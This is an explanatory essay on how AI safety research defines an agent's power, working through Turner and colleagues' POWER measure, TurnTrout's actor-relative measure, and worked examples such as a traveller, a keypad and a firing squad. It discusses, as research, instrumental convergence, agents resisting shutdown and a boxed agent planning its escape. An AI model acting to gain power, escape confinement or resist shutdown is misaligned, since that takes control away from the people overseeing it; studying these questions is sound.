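# Defining the power of an AI agent: what it could achieve in principle and what it can actually exploit

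## What a definition of an agent's power is for, and how to test one

In research on artificial intelligence, an agent's power is its ability to achieve many different goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Power is central to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because a capable system with a badly chosen goal might do its worst damage by first gaining control of money, computers or people. To judge whether a system is gaining power, researchers need a definition of power, and the existing definitions conflict.

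The main disagreement is over whether a plan only has to exist or the agent must also be able to find it. Suppose a person is standing in front of a locked safe. They could open it within a minute by dialing the right combination, but they don't know it. The contents are within their power under the first kind of definition, because a plan for getting them exists, but not under the second, because the person can't find that plan.

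### A day out as a decision problem

Much of the formal work uses a model of the world called a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For example, suppose a traveller starts at home and can walk to a café or to a railway station. From the station, trains run to a beach and to a museum. Each move takes an hour, and a traveller who reaches the café, the beach or the museum stays there. These five places are the states, and every probability is 0 or 1 because the trains always run.

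A policy, or plan, specifies what the agent does in each state. A reward function assigns each state a number for how well it serves one goal. If the goal is a day by the sea, the beach might get 1, the café (which has a view of the water) 0.5, and everywhere else 0. The discount rate, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much weight future rewards get. At a discount rate of 0.9, a reward one hour away counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward now, and a reward two hours away counts 0.81 times as much.

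The optimal value of a state is the most discounted reward that any policy could collect from there. In the standard model, rewards continue forever, and discounting keeps their sum finite. The beach plan earns nothing at home or at the station and then 1 an hour from the second hour on, for a discounted total of 0.81/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1. The café plan earns 0.5 an hour from the first hour on, for a total of 0.45/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5. The optimal value of being at home is therefore 8.1 for this goal. If the traveller is more impatient, with a discount rate of 0.4, the café plan is better, at about 0.33 compared with 0.27 for the beach.

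Optimal value depends only on the map, the goal and the discount rate, so it is 8.1 whether or not the traveller knows that the town has a station. A newcomer who doesn't know about the station walks to the café and collects 4.5.

### Power as an ability

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Philosophers call this the dispositional view, and the paper credits it to the philosopher Sattarov. An agent can have an ability without using it, just as a glass is fragile even when nobody has broken it, a comparison made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010). The political theorist Steven Lukes came round to the same view of social power, and in 2005 called it "a potentiality that may never be actualized". An agent's behaviour alone therefore doesn't show how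 much power it has. For example, an AI system that has never copied itself to another computer may still be able to.

According to the best-known analysis of ability, a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Formal measures of power are defined in much the same way, by how well an agent would achieve a given goal if it pursued that goal. They differ in how much "trying" is taken to include.

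Philosophers distinguish between general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, because she has no racquet or ball. Peter Morriss draws a similar distinction between "ability" and "ableness". As *Power to and power over* (2012) explains his terms, ability covers all the outcomes a person could bring about if certain conditions occurred, and ableness covers only those she can bring about under the conditions that actually hold. Ableness is usually what matters for AI safety. For example, a system that could run a data centre if someone gave it the passwords becomes more dangerous once it has them.

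Philosophers also distinguish simple ability from intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, but not the intentional ability, because they had no control over the result. Similarly, the person at the safe can dial the right numbers, but not on purpose. Optimal value doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends only on the best policy, and some policy dials the right numbers.

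The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) surveys an older debate about power *to* bring things about and power *over* other people. Thomas Hobbes described a person's power as the present means to some future good, which is power to. Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Lukes at first rejected power-to definitions because they hide the conflict between people, but later treated power over people as one capacity among others. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg treat power to and power over as different meanings of the word. *Power to and power over* concludes that they are two aspects of a single concept, because power to do things in a society depends on relations with others.

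The main definitions in AI safety measure an agent's power to achieve goals, although much of the worry is about its power over people. David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of arguments for AI catastrophe, argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that an agent in a better position to achieve its goals might use that position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. He concludes that unless we specify the agent's goals, we can't infer that humans would lose control. This seems right about the definitions. They can capture power over people only indirectly, when getting people to comply, or stopping them from interfering, makes many goals achievable.

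### What people want the definition for

These disputes may have lasted so long because theorists study power for different purposes, and a definition that suits one purpose may suit another poorly. In AI safety, a definition of power has three uses: predicting whether AI agents will seek power, limiting how much they gain, and tracking how much people keep.

Prediction rests on instrumental convergence, an idea that Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made prominent. It is the claim that some means are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so agents with quite different goals will tend to pursue the same means. The usual examples are staying in operation, gathering resources and gaining information.

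Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that many if not all of these examples come under the heading of power, because an agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue anything, and resources and information both add to what it can do. If so, a forecaster who knows nothing about an AI system's final goals could still predict something about its behaviour. This requires a definition of power that can rank the agent's options without knowledge of those goals. Tarsney proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options an agent might face, so in many situations it gives no forecast. He expects the forecasts to be more informative for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

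A definition can also make claims about power empty. If "power" just means whatever helps an agent achieve its goals, then agents have a reason to want it by definition. A substantive argument has to show which concrete actions, such as resisting shutdown, increase an agent's measured power. Even then, Thorstad points out, agents don't necessarily pursue what would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

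To limit an AI agent's power, a designer needs something to put into the system's objective, typically a penalty for side effects, which researchers call an impact measure. An agent that fetches coffee should receive little or no penalty for crossing the room and a large one for taking over the building's locks. The designer needs a score for each action before the agent takes it. Underestimating is the dangerous error, because it lets through an action that gives the agent more power than anyone noticed.

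When we track human power, the harmful error is an overestimate, not an underestimate. A measure that counts plans people would never find can show them as powerful after they have lost everything they know how to use. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an objective that would have an AI system try to preserve and increase the power of the people around it. They want the measure to allow for what those people know, what they expect of one another, and the mistakes they make.

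Limiting an AI's power can also conflict with protecting people's power. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that does research and shares its findings with a human, though only the robot can understand some of them. The human gains power, but the robot gains more. A cap on the robot's power might rule out the research, even though the research would score well on a measure of human power. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether such a robot is a problem.

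### Two accounts from one researcher

Alex Turner proposed both main accounts. One, which he developed with co-authors, is a formal measure written POWER. It averages a state's optimal value over many reward functions, then corrects for the present state and rescales the result. In the travel example, the average would cover people who want different things, such as the sea, paintings or coffee, each following the best plan for their goal. Turner and his co-authors chose optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for "highly intelligent agents", and left it to later work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn.

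The other account comes from a short talk in June 2020, published under Turner's online name, TurnTrout. He proposed scoring how well an actor would do across many goals, using its own way of turning a goal and a history of observations into a plan. One reason was that average optimal value rates even a person facing a firing squad as powerful. On this account, power consists of easily exploitable opportunities, meaning the routes to many goals that the actor can find and use. Such measures are actor-relative. The newcomer at home scores 4.5 for a day by the sea, and 8.1 once someone mentions the trains.

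### Five checks

Counting an agent's resources would be simpler, but Morriss calls the reduction of power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, answers that it is no fallacy if one measures resources relationally, because what money can do for its owner depends on how much everyone else has. But measuring resources this way still requires working out what the agent could do with them in its situation, which is the hard part. Any definition of power has to address this problem, and the five checks below test how well it does so.

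1. A free agent scores above a restrained or switched-off one. Turner and colleagues use the example of a physically restrained person, who finds most goals harder to pursue. In the travel example, locking the front door cuts the optimal value of home for a day by the sea from 8.1 to 0. The lock costs nothing to someone who only wants to stay in, so the comparison has to hold over a fair spread of goals and not for every single one.

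2. The score depends on who the actor is. A local and a newcomer at the same front door have the same map and different prospects. Extra options can even hurt: for people who sometimes choose wrongly, Heitzig and Potham show, a long enough menu lowers the chance of getting any particular thing by so much that power falls.

3. The score moves when the actor gains or loses something. This is harder to satisfy than it looks. After the 2020 talk Rob Miles asked about an agent shut in a box that has already thought of a good plan for getting out, since it seems to have the outside world's opportunities while still inside. The travel example has the same feature. At a discount rate of 0.99 the optimal value for a day by the sea is 98.01 at home and 99 at the station, so the walk that brings the trains within reach changes the score by about one per cent.

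4. Influence that serves no goal does not raise the score. Someone who can arrange the pebbles on a drive in a million ways has a great deal of influence over the pebbles and hardly more power. This check bears hardest on empowerment, a measure of how much information an agent's actions can carry into later states, which, Heitzig and Potham object, has no clear reading in terms of attaining goals. The check needs a list of goals to go with it, however. If every arrangement of pebbles counts as a goal someone might have, then arranging pebbles is power after all.

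5. Someone can compute the score, or at least estimate it. Finding the best policy for one reward function is already hard in a large world, and POWER averages over many. Heitzig and Potham can calculate their measure exactly by working backwards from the end states, but only in small models, and they leave methods for larger ones to a later paper. Actor-relative measures bring a further difficulty, because the person computing them must know which plans the actor would find. When Ben Pace asked how to tell findable plans from unfindable ones, TurnTrout suggested limiting the actor's data or cutting off its search after a set time, and said that he had no clean answer yet.

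## Calculating power as the average value of the best plan

The optimal value of a state measures how well an agent could do at one goal from there. Turner and colleagues turn this into a measure of power by averaging over many goals. To estimate the average for a given state, you can draw a reward function at random, find the best plan for it, record the plan's value, and repeat. With enough draws, the mean of the recorded values approaches the state's average optimal value. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Turner noted that ordinary language also ties power to ability, since the French word *pouvoir* means both "to be able to" and "power".

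The draws come from a goal distribution, which gives each possible reward function a weight. Thorstad interprets the weights as degrees of belief about which reward function applies. The paper's main numerical example draws each state's reward independently, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. In the travel example, one draw might give the beach 0.9 and the café 0.2, and the next might reverse them. This uniform distribution keeps the arithmetic simple, but real goals don't follow it, and other distributions can change which states score highest.

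For every draw, the agent picks its plan after learning the goal. If it had to commit to a plan first, every plan would earn an average reward of 1/2 per hour when rewards are uniformly distributed, because every place would have the same expected reward. No state would then give more power than another. So options add to the score only because the agent can match its plan to its goal.

### Two faults in the simple average

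Average optimal value includes the reward for the agent's current state, and the agent cannot affect that reward. A traveller sitting in the café collects the café's reward for the present hour whatever she decides. If most of the goals in the distribution favour cafés, that reward raises her average optimal value even though it has nothing to do with what she can bring about.

The other fault is that the average grows without limit as the discount rate approaches 1. The weights on present and future hours add up to 10 at a discount rate of 0.9 and to 100 at 0.99. A traveller who can never leave the café therefore has an average optimal value of 5 at a discount rate of 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. An agent with a discount rate of 0.9 can't score above 10 even if it can go anywhere it likes, so it would count as less powerful than the trapped traveller with a discount rate of 0.99.

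### The formula for POWER

The final measure corrects both faults. Write γ (gamma) for the discount rate, R(s) for the reward of the present state s, and V(s) for its optimal value under the same reward function. Then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where the average runs over the goal distribution.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present step. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. At a discount rate of 0.9, the next step counts for 0.1 of the total, the step after that for 0.09, and the one after that for 0.081. POWER is therefore the weighted average reward per step that the best plan earns from the next step on, averaged over goals. It is on the same scale as the rewards, so if they run from 0 to 1, POWER does too.

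The day by the sea illustrates the corrections for a single goal. The optimal value of home was 8.1 and home itself had a reward of 0, so the corrected figure is (0.1/0.9) × 8.1 = 0.9. This is a weighted average of the traveller's rewards after she leaves home. Her next hour, at the station, has a reward of 0 and a weight of 0.1, while all her later hours, at the beach, have a reward of 1 each and a combined weight of 0.9.

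### Three states, worked through

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with three states. The first is a dead end, such as being shut down, where the agent stays forever. In the second, which we can call the shuttle state, the agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state, but it has to come straight back. In the third, the free-choice state, the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring state and stay there.

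To score them, we need the average value of the best of several random rewards. For n independent, uniform draws between 0 and 1, this average is n/(n + 1). The n draws cut the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps. By symmetry, the gaps have the same average length, 1/(n + 1), and the best draw lies one gap below 1. So one draw averages 1/2, the better of two averages 2/3, and the best of three averages 3/4.

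In the dead end, the agent can be in only one place, so the state's POWER is 1/2 at every discount rate. In the free-choice state, the agent can choose whichever of two places its goal favours and stay there from the next step on, so that state's POWER is 2/3.

An agent that starts in the shuttle state stays there if it prefers that state. If it prefers the neighbouring state, it moves there on the first step, returns on the second, and keeps alternating. Either way, it gets the higher of the two rewards on odd steps, which averages 2/3, and the shuttle state's reward on even steps, which averages 1/2. Odd steps carry 1/(1 + γ) of the total weight and even steps carry γ/(1 + γ), so the POWER of the shuttle state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or 0.611 at a discount rate of 0.5.

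| State | Average optimal value at γ = 0.5 | at γ = 0.9 | at γ = 0.99 | POWER at γ = 0.5 | at γ = 0.9 | at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 1.00 | 5.00 | 50.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Shuttle | 1.11 | 5.79 | 58.29 | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Free choice | 1.17 | 6.50 | 66.50 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The shuttle state loses POWER as the agent becomes more patient. An impatient agent cares mostly about the next step, when it can choose between two states. As its patience grows, it cares more about the long run, when it can spend only half its time in the neighbouring state, even if that state is better.

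An agent with no choices scores 1/2 rather than 0 because the subtraction removes only the present step's reward, and an agent in a dead end keeps collecting the same reward at every later step. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, holds that a measure of power should track "steering, not luck", meaning the ability to change outcomes rather than how good the reachable outcomes already are. POWER fails this requirement. With uniform rewards this does little harm, because every state's score includes the same 1/2, so we can read 1/2 as the bottom of the scale. The problem is more serious with other goal distributions. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal in the distribution is to be in the shutdown state, an agent that has been shut down gets the highest possible POWER, even though it has no control over anything.

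### How high POWER can go, and how fast it can change

POWER can't exceed the reward of the best state in the world, averaged over goals. An agent reaches this maximum if it can get to any state in a single step and stay there. With uniform rewards and n states, the maximum is n/(n + 1). The travel example has five places, so POWER there can't exceed 5/6, or about 0.833.

If the traveller has to go out, her best plan for each goal is either the café or an hour at the station followed by the better of the beach and the museum. Her actual score at home is the value of the best plan averaged over goals, which is 2/3 + γ²/12, or 0.734 when the discount rate γ is 0.9. The score is close to 2/3 if she is very impatient, because only the next hour matters and she is choosing between the café and the station. It approaches 3/4 as she becomes more patient, because the hour at the station matters less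 and she is in effect choosing among the café, the beach and the museum.

Turner and colleagues also prove that two states have nearly equal POWER if the agent can go from either to the other in one step with certainty. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the scores differ by at most 1 − γ, because an agent in the weaker state can move to the stronger one in a single step, which carries a weight of only 1 − γ. At a discount rate of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. While the bank is open, money in an account gives a patient person almost the same POWER as the same money in a wallet.

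A lemma in the proof implies a limit on how much power one action can add, even if the agent can't go back. With rewards between 0 and 1, the POWER of a state is at least γ times the expected POWER after the agent's best next action, so no single action can raise expected POWER by more than 1 − γ. A patient agent (one with γ close to 1) that plans perfectly therefore already has almost all the power that its next action could bring.

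Losses have no such limit. At a discount rate of 0.99, the traveller's POWER is 0.748 at home and drops to 0.5 when she enters the café, which she can never leave. Gains can still build up over many steps, since the bound rises from 0.01 for one step to 0.63 for 100. But at each step, the measure responds much more strongly to lost options than to new ones. It therefore does poorly on the check that the score should move when an actor gains something.

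### Power-seeking as a comparison between actions

On this account, an agent seeks power only relative to another action it could have taken. One action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high. Going to the station seeks more POWER than going to the café, because the station leaves the traveller with a choice of two places and a POWER of 2/3, while the café leaves her with a POWER of 1/2.

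Both actions, however, lower her POWER from the 0.734 she had at home, because choosing the station rules out the café and choosing the café rules out everything else. An action can be power-seeking in this sense without increasing the agent's power, as long as it preserves more of it than the alternative would.

When an action has uncertain results, we compare it with others by its average value over those results. Suppose there is an even chance that a strike has stopped the trains, which would leave the traveller stuck at the station for good. The station is then worth 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.583 on average, still more than the café.

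The definition doesn't imply that agents will choose actions that lead to more POWER. Turner and colleagues prove separately that, in certain kinds of environment, most goals favour such actions.

### Death, restraint and wealth

The measure gives sensible results in the cases most people would try first. With uniform rewards, no state can have less POWER than a dead end, because an agent could always ignore its goal, follow some fixed plan and get an average reward of 1/2, the same as in a dead end. If death or shutdown is a dead end, it therefore has the lowest possible POWER.

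Locking the traveller in at home also lowers her POWER, from 0.734 to 0.5. More generally, a restraint that removes some of an agent's plans and adds none can't improve the agent's best plan for any goal, so POWER can only fall or stay the same, whatever the goal distribution. Oberman uses the same idea to compare states without a goal distribution, counting one state as giving at least as much power as another if the first has an equal or higher optimal value for every goal. This leaves many pairs of states unranked, because each state is better for some goals. To rank those pairs, a measure has to weigh the goals against each other, as POWER does.

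Money raises POWER through what it can buy. Suppose the traveller can't afford a train ticket and can end up only in the café or waiting at the station. Her POWER at home is then the average of the better of two draws, 2/3. At a discount rate of 0.9, having the fare raises it to 0.734. If the trains stop running permanently, the same money adds nothing. Nobody has to decide in advance that money is a resource, because its value follows from the map.

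The same reasoning applies to assets we don't usually call wealth. On AXRP, Turner described someone who needs things from the grocery store and could either ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get out of their life. Every option the person would have after insulting the friend has a matching option after asking for a lift, but the reverse isn't true. Asking is therefore the more POWER-seeking choice. Breaking a vase is similar, because an agent can break an intact vase later but can't restore a broken one.

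These results depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Turner about Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. If the final screen shows how the game went, a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of different endings. If every game ends on the same blank screen, there is only one ending, so a perfectly patient player, with a discount rate of 1, has no reason to stay alive because only the ending matters to it. Turner agreed that this is a poor model of how a smart agent would behave, and suggested using discount rates that are high but below 1, so that the time before the end still counts.

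The differences between scores also become tiny at the top of the scale. Under uniform rewards, a patient agent scores about 0.9 if it can choose among 9 final states, 0.99 if it can choose among 99, and 0.999 if it can choose among 999. The ranking is right, but an AI system whose attainable outcomes went from 99 to 999 would gain only 0.009, so a designer who wanted to cap its power couldn't rely on the raw difference.

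### The assumption of perfect knowledge and planning

All of these scores assume that the agent follows the best plan for whatever goal it has. To do that, it must know exactly how the world works, including the probability of every result of every action, see which state it is in, and find the best plan without error, however long the calculation would take.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent and that learned policies are rarely optimal, even when they are better than any human's. But they note that research on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from reward, aims to bring learned policies closer to the optimum, and they expect their main conclusions to carry over. On AXRP, Turner said that the paper by itself shouldn't change anyone's view of real-world AI risk very much, because it assumes optimal policies and full observability.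 He added that an agent that can't conceive of power-seeking plans won't carry them out.

The assumption makes POWER an upper limit on what an agent in a given state could achieve on average, since no agent can do better than the best plan. This is an advantage when the purpose is to limit an AI system. But POWER can greatly overstate what an agent can actually achieve, as it does for the person facing a firing squad.

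### Replacing the best plan with the plan the agent has

Appendix C of the paper relaxes the assumption, starting with the example of a lottery. Some policy has you buy the winning ticket, so the prize counts toward your optimal value, but it would be wrong to say that you have the power to win.

The remedy is to add a function called "pol", which represents how the agent makes plans. It takes a goal and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows. The revised measure is the same as POWER, except that it uses the value of this policy instead of the optimal value. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

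In the appendix's example, the number of actions available to the agent in each state is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. At the start, half of the actions lead to a left branch and half to a right branch. On the left, half lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, there are three final states. Two of them can each be reached by only one action, and all the other actions lead to the third. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon learn to reach the other states, but it will almost certainly never discover the two actions that lead to these rare ones.

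The appendix compares an agent that knows nothing and acts at random, an agent that knows everything except the two rare actions, and an agent that plans perfectly. With uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1, the n/(n + 1) rule gives these scores:

| What the agent knows | At the start | On the left branch | On the right branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All but the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
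| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The agent that knows everything has more power on the right, where it can choose among three final states. The right branch is a dead end for the agent that doesn't know the rare actions, so this agent has more power on the left. Assuming optimality can therefore change which of two actions counts as seeking power, as well as inflate the scores.

The table also shows that an agent can gain power without moving. At the start, its score rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6 purely because it learns more. Similarly, in the travel example, the newcomer who knows only about the café has a score at home that rises from 1/2 to 0.734 when someone tells her about the trains, while her ordinary POWER stays at 0.734. A designer therefore can't rely on POWER to detect such increases, even though it is an upper limit on the agent's power.

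Under the revised measure, an agent can also score lower than it would at a dead end. An agent that can choose between two places but reliably picks the worse one would average 1/3, compared with 1/2 for an agent with no choice. The lower score seems right for an agent that plans so badly that having options makes it do worse.

Appendix C doesn't explain how to determine pol for a real person or AI system, and the theorems in the body of the paper concern optimal policies. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), later extended the results about power-seeking to many other ways of making decisions. The revised measure also ignores what an agent would learn along the way, unless the modeller makes the agent's knowledge part of the state, because the policies that pol returns depend only on the present state, not on what has happened so far. An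 agent that doesn't know the combination of a safe today but would work it out by tomorrow gets no credit for what is inside.

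## Allowing for what the actor can find and carry out

In his June 2020 talk, TurnTrout asked his listeners to imagine a dozen soldiers about to shoot them. Most people would say that someone in this position has almost no power, but measured by average optimal value, that person is probably quite powerful.

This is because the best plan is chosen from all possible plans. The person can still move, and the soldiers are watching them. A human brain isn't a secure system, so some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate anyone who saw it. If so, the best plan for almost any goal is to perform the twitches, walk away and pursue the goal. The twitching takes only a few seconds, which hardly matter to a patient agent. The person's POWER is therefore about the same as if the soldiers weren't there.

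Readers of the transcript disagreed about whether such twitches exist. One cited epilepsy and expected that, for any given person, some sight could disable their brain. Another found this plausible but wasn't sure it was probable. The argument doesn't depend on twitches, since any series of movements or words that stopped the soldiers would have the same effect on the average. If nothing would stop them, POWER is low too, and this example fails. But the same point can be made with a lottery ticket or a combination lock, where a successful plan certainly exists.

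TurnTrout thought that either the person's power really is low and the measure is wrong, or the feeling of being powerful is "wholly subjective" and there is nothing to measure. He preferred to fix the measure.

### The actor as an algorithm

He addresses this by treating the actor as an algorithm that takes in a goal and the actor's observation history and returns a policy. The actor's power is what these policies would achieve in its actual situation, averaged over many goals.

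For the person facing the soldiers, the algorithm has roughly human ability to learn and plan. Depending on the goal, it might return a policy of pleading, running or standing still. It won't return the right series of twitches, because no human could work them out in time. The person dies under almost all the policies it returns, so the average is low.

The talk gives the idea in words. In the notation of the previous section, the two measures are:

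Best plan: POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Actor's own plan: POWER_A(h) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V_A(h) − R(s)]

Here A is the actor's algorithm, h is the history so far, and V_A(h) is the value of the policy that A returns for the reward function R after that history.

The second formula is close to the revised measure that Turner and colleagues describe in their Appendix C, where a function called "pol" supplies the agent's policies, but A also takes the history into account. The same person in the same room can therefore score differently before and after reading a note. If A returns policies that respond to new observations, the score also reflects what the actor would learn on the way, such as a combination it would get by phoning the locksmith.

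Treating people as algorithms also helps with an old puzzle about determinism. If each person will only ever take one course of action, it's hard to see what it means to say that they could have achieved something else. But we can still ask what an algorithm would return for a different input. For example, even if nobody ever enters 7 × 8 into a calculator, it would have returned 56 if someone had. TurnTrout suggested making sense of power in a deterministic universe the same way, by asking how well a person's algorithm would do if it had other goals.

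### A door with a code

Suppose an agent can already bring about either of two outcomes, and seven more lie behind a locked door that opens with the right four-digit code. As before, each outcome's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, and the agent is so patient that time spent at the keypad doesn't matter. By the n/(n + 1) rule, an agent scores 2/3 if it can choose among two outcomes and 0.9 if it can choose among all nine.

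The agent's POWER is 0.9 whether or not it knows the code, because some plan enters the right digits. If it can try g different codes at random, it opens the door with probability g/10,000, so its actor-relative score is 2/3 + (g/10,000) × (0.9 − 2/3).

| What the agent can do | Chance of opening the door | Actor-relative score | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one guess | 0.01% | 0.6667 | 0.9 |
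| Make 1,000 guesses | 10% | 0.69 | 0.9 |
| Make 5,000 guesses | 50% | 0.7833 | 0.9 |
| Enter the code, which someone has told it | 100% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A single guess is worth about 0.00002. Learning the code is worth 0.23 to an agent with only one guess, even though the door hasn't changed.

The score depends on what the agent's plans would really achieve, which can be very different from what the agent expects. Suppose a wrong code sets off an alarm that leaves the agent with only one of its two original outcomes. An agent that knows it has no idea what the code is does best to leave the keypad alone, and scores 0.6667. An agent that is certain of a wrong code does worse. For 2/9 of its goals, the best of the nine outcomes is one of the two it already has, so it takes that outcome and gets 0.9 on average. For the other 7/9, it enters the wrong code and ends up with an outcome whose reward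 averages only 0.45. Its overall score is 0.55, so its false belief has reduced its power.

### Knowing that a plan exists and knowing which one it is

The agent at the keypad knows that one of 10,000 codes opens the door, but not which one. Philosophers and logicians say it has *de dicto* knowledge of a winning plan, meaning it knows that some plan would work. It lacks *de re* knowledge, because there is no particular plan that it knows would work.

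*Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) presents a formal language that can express both knowing that a winning move exists and knowing which move it is. In one of its examples, player A makes a move, and player B then knows that she has a winning reply but not which one. The same is true of a children's guessing game in which A hides a coin in one hand and B knows that either "left" or "right" will win. The formal language expresses the difference through the order of "knows" and "there exists". B knows that there exists a winning move, but there doesn't exist a move that B knows will win. The paper concludes that an agent needs de re knowledge, which here means knowing which move wins, to have an effective strategy.

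POWER doesn't require even de dicto knowledge, so the seven outcomes behind the door count toward it whether or not the agent knows the door exists.

Logicians who study what agents can bring about often build a knowledge requirement into the definition of a strategy. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) requires a strategy to make the same choice in any two situations that the agent can't tell apart. The agent at the keypad could be in any of 10,000 situations, one for each possible code, and can't tell them apart. Under any strategy, it must therefore enter the same first code in all of them, and that code opens the door in only one.

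This requirement isn't enough by itself. Suppose the code is 4071. The strategy "enter 4071" makes the same choice in all 10,000 situations, and it happens to work in the real one. Whether the agent counts as able to open the door depends on which kind of ability we mean, and *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) distinguishes two. The agent has "objective" ability, which only requires a strategy that succeeds from the actual state, but lacks "subjective" ability, which requires the strategy to succeed from every state the agent considers possible. The paper favors the subjective version because it fits games such as poker and bridge, where a player wants a strategy that wins whatever cards the opponents hold.

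Subjective ability gives the right answer for an agent with one guess, but it is all or nothing. An agent with 9,999 guesses doesn't have the subjective ability to open the door, because it would leave one code untried. Its actor-relative score is just under 0.9, almost the same as if it knew the code. The score is much more useful than the yes-or-no answer for judging how dangerous it would be to leave this agent at the keypad.

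Memory is one of two other differences. The strategies in *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* depend only on the present state. If the keypad looks the same after each failed attempt, an agent following such a strategy will enter the same wrong code forever. TurnTrout's actor can use its history, so it can rule out the codes it has already tried.

The other is limited thinking. In chess, both players can see the whole board, so a rule about situations that look alike makes no difference. In any position, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. These logics count a player who can force a win as able to win, even if finding the moves would take more computation than anyone could ever do. TurnTrout's measure counts only what her own algorithm would find.

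The logical definitions are also hard to apply. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* reports that deciding whether an agent has an ability under imperfect information is complete for the complexity class Δ₂ᵖ. This makes it at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, and nobody has found an efficient general method for those. Adding a knowledge requirement therefore doesn't make ability easier to compute, even when we know exactly what the agent can see.

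### Actors with no place to put a goal

After the talk, Daniel Filan questioned whether real agents take goals as inputs. Standard algorithms for learning from reward, such as Q-learning and PPO, do, since they take a reward function and a stream of experience and produce a policy. But the trained network, such as one that plays an Atari game, takes in the screen and outputs a joystick move. It may have a goal somewhere in its parameters, but there is no obvious way to swap in a different one and see what the network would do.

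TurnTrout replied that even if we can't literally divide a person into an algorithm and a goal, the division is a useful abstraction for understanding what people mean by power. He agreed that this inability would be a serious problem for anyone trying to compute the measure for a real agent, and said that for now he saw it as more of a conceptual tool.

If we treated the training method as the actor to get around the problem, the score would measure how well newly trained networks would do at various goals. That is closer to the power of whoever runs the training than to the power of the network already playing. The objection is weaker for a system that takes written instructions, since we can give it a new goal by typing one. But the system may refuse some goals or put little effort into them, and its results would then understate what it could do if it tried.

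### Deciding which plans an actor could find

Ben Pace, who had asked how to tell findable plans from unfindable ones, thought that much depended on the notion of an attainable policy. He also didn't know how to measure when an AI system becomes able to find plans for taking much more control over the world.

TurnTrout first suggested imagining an algorithm about as intelligent as a human by a general standard such as the Legg–Hutter metric, which scores an agent by how well it does across many environments. This fixes the actor's overall ability, but two equally intelligent people can still think of different plans. He also suggested limiting the actor's history or the time it spends searching.

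For the keypad, a limit on search is a limit on the number of guesses. In the table, the score rises from 0.69 with 1,000 guesses to 0.9 with 10,000. We can list and count the possible plans for the keypad, but not for a prisoner thinking about how to escape, whose chance of finding a good plan depends on what they happen to notice and how long they have. One evaluator might allow an hour of thinking and another a month, and they could reach very different scores for the same prisoner. It would help to report the score for several limits, as the table does.

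The right limit on the search also depends on whether overestimating or underestimating power is worse. It is safer to assume a long search when limiting an AI system's power, and a short one when tracking how much power people keep.

### Actors that already have a plan

Rob Miles gave the example of a boxed agent that already has a plan for getting out. If power is defined in terms of optimal value, it is unclear how such an agent's power could change over time, a problem TurnTrout called "the big issue" with the definition. An agent with consistent beliefs about the future can't expect to become more powerful, because its present estimate of its power already includes any gain it expects.

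In the keypad example, an agent with 1,000 guesses starts with a score of 0.69. Once it has used them all, there is a 10% chance that the door is open and its score is 0.9, and a 90% chance that the door is still shut and its score is 0.6667. Weighted by probability, these scores average 0.69, so the agent's score will change but won't go up on average.

TurnTrout said that an agent's power changes when something surprises it. If escaping is too hard, or the agent thinks it is, and then someone lets it out, the agent sees itself as gaining a lot of power. A mistaken belief that escape is too hard can confine the agent as much as a lock can. If the door at the keypad were unlocked all along, but the agent was sure it was locked and never tried the handle, its score would be 0.6667.

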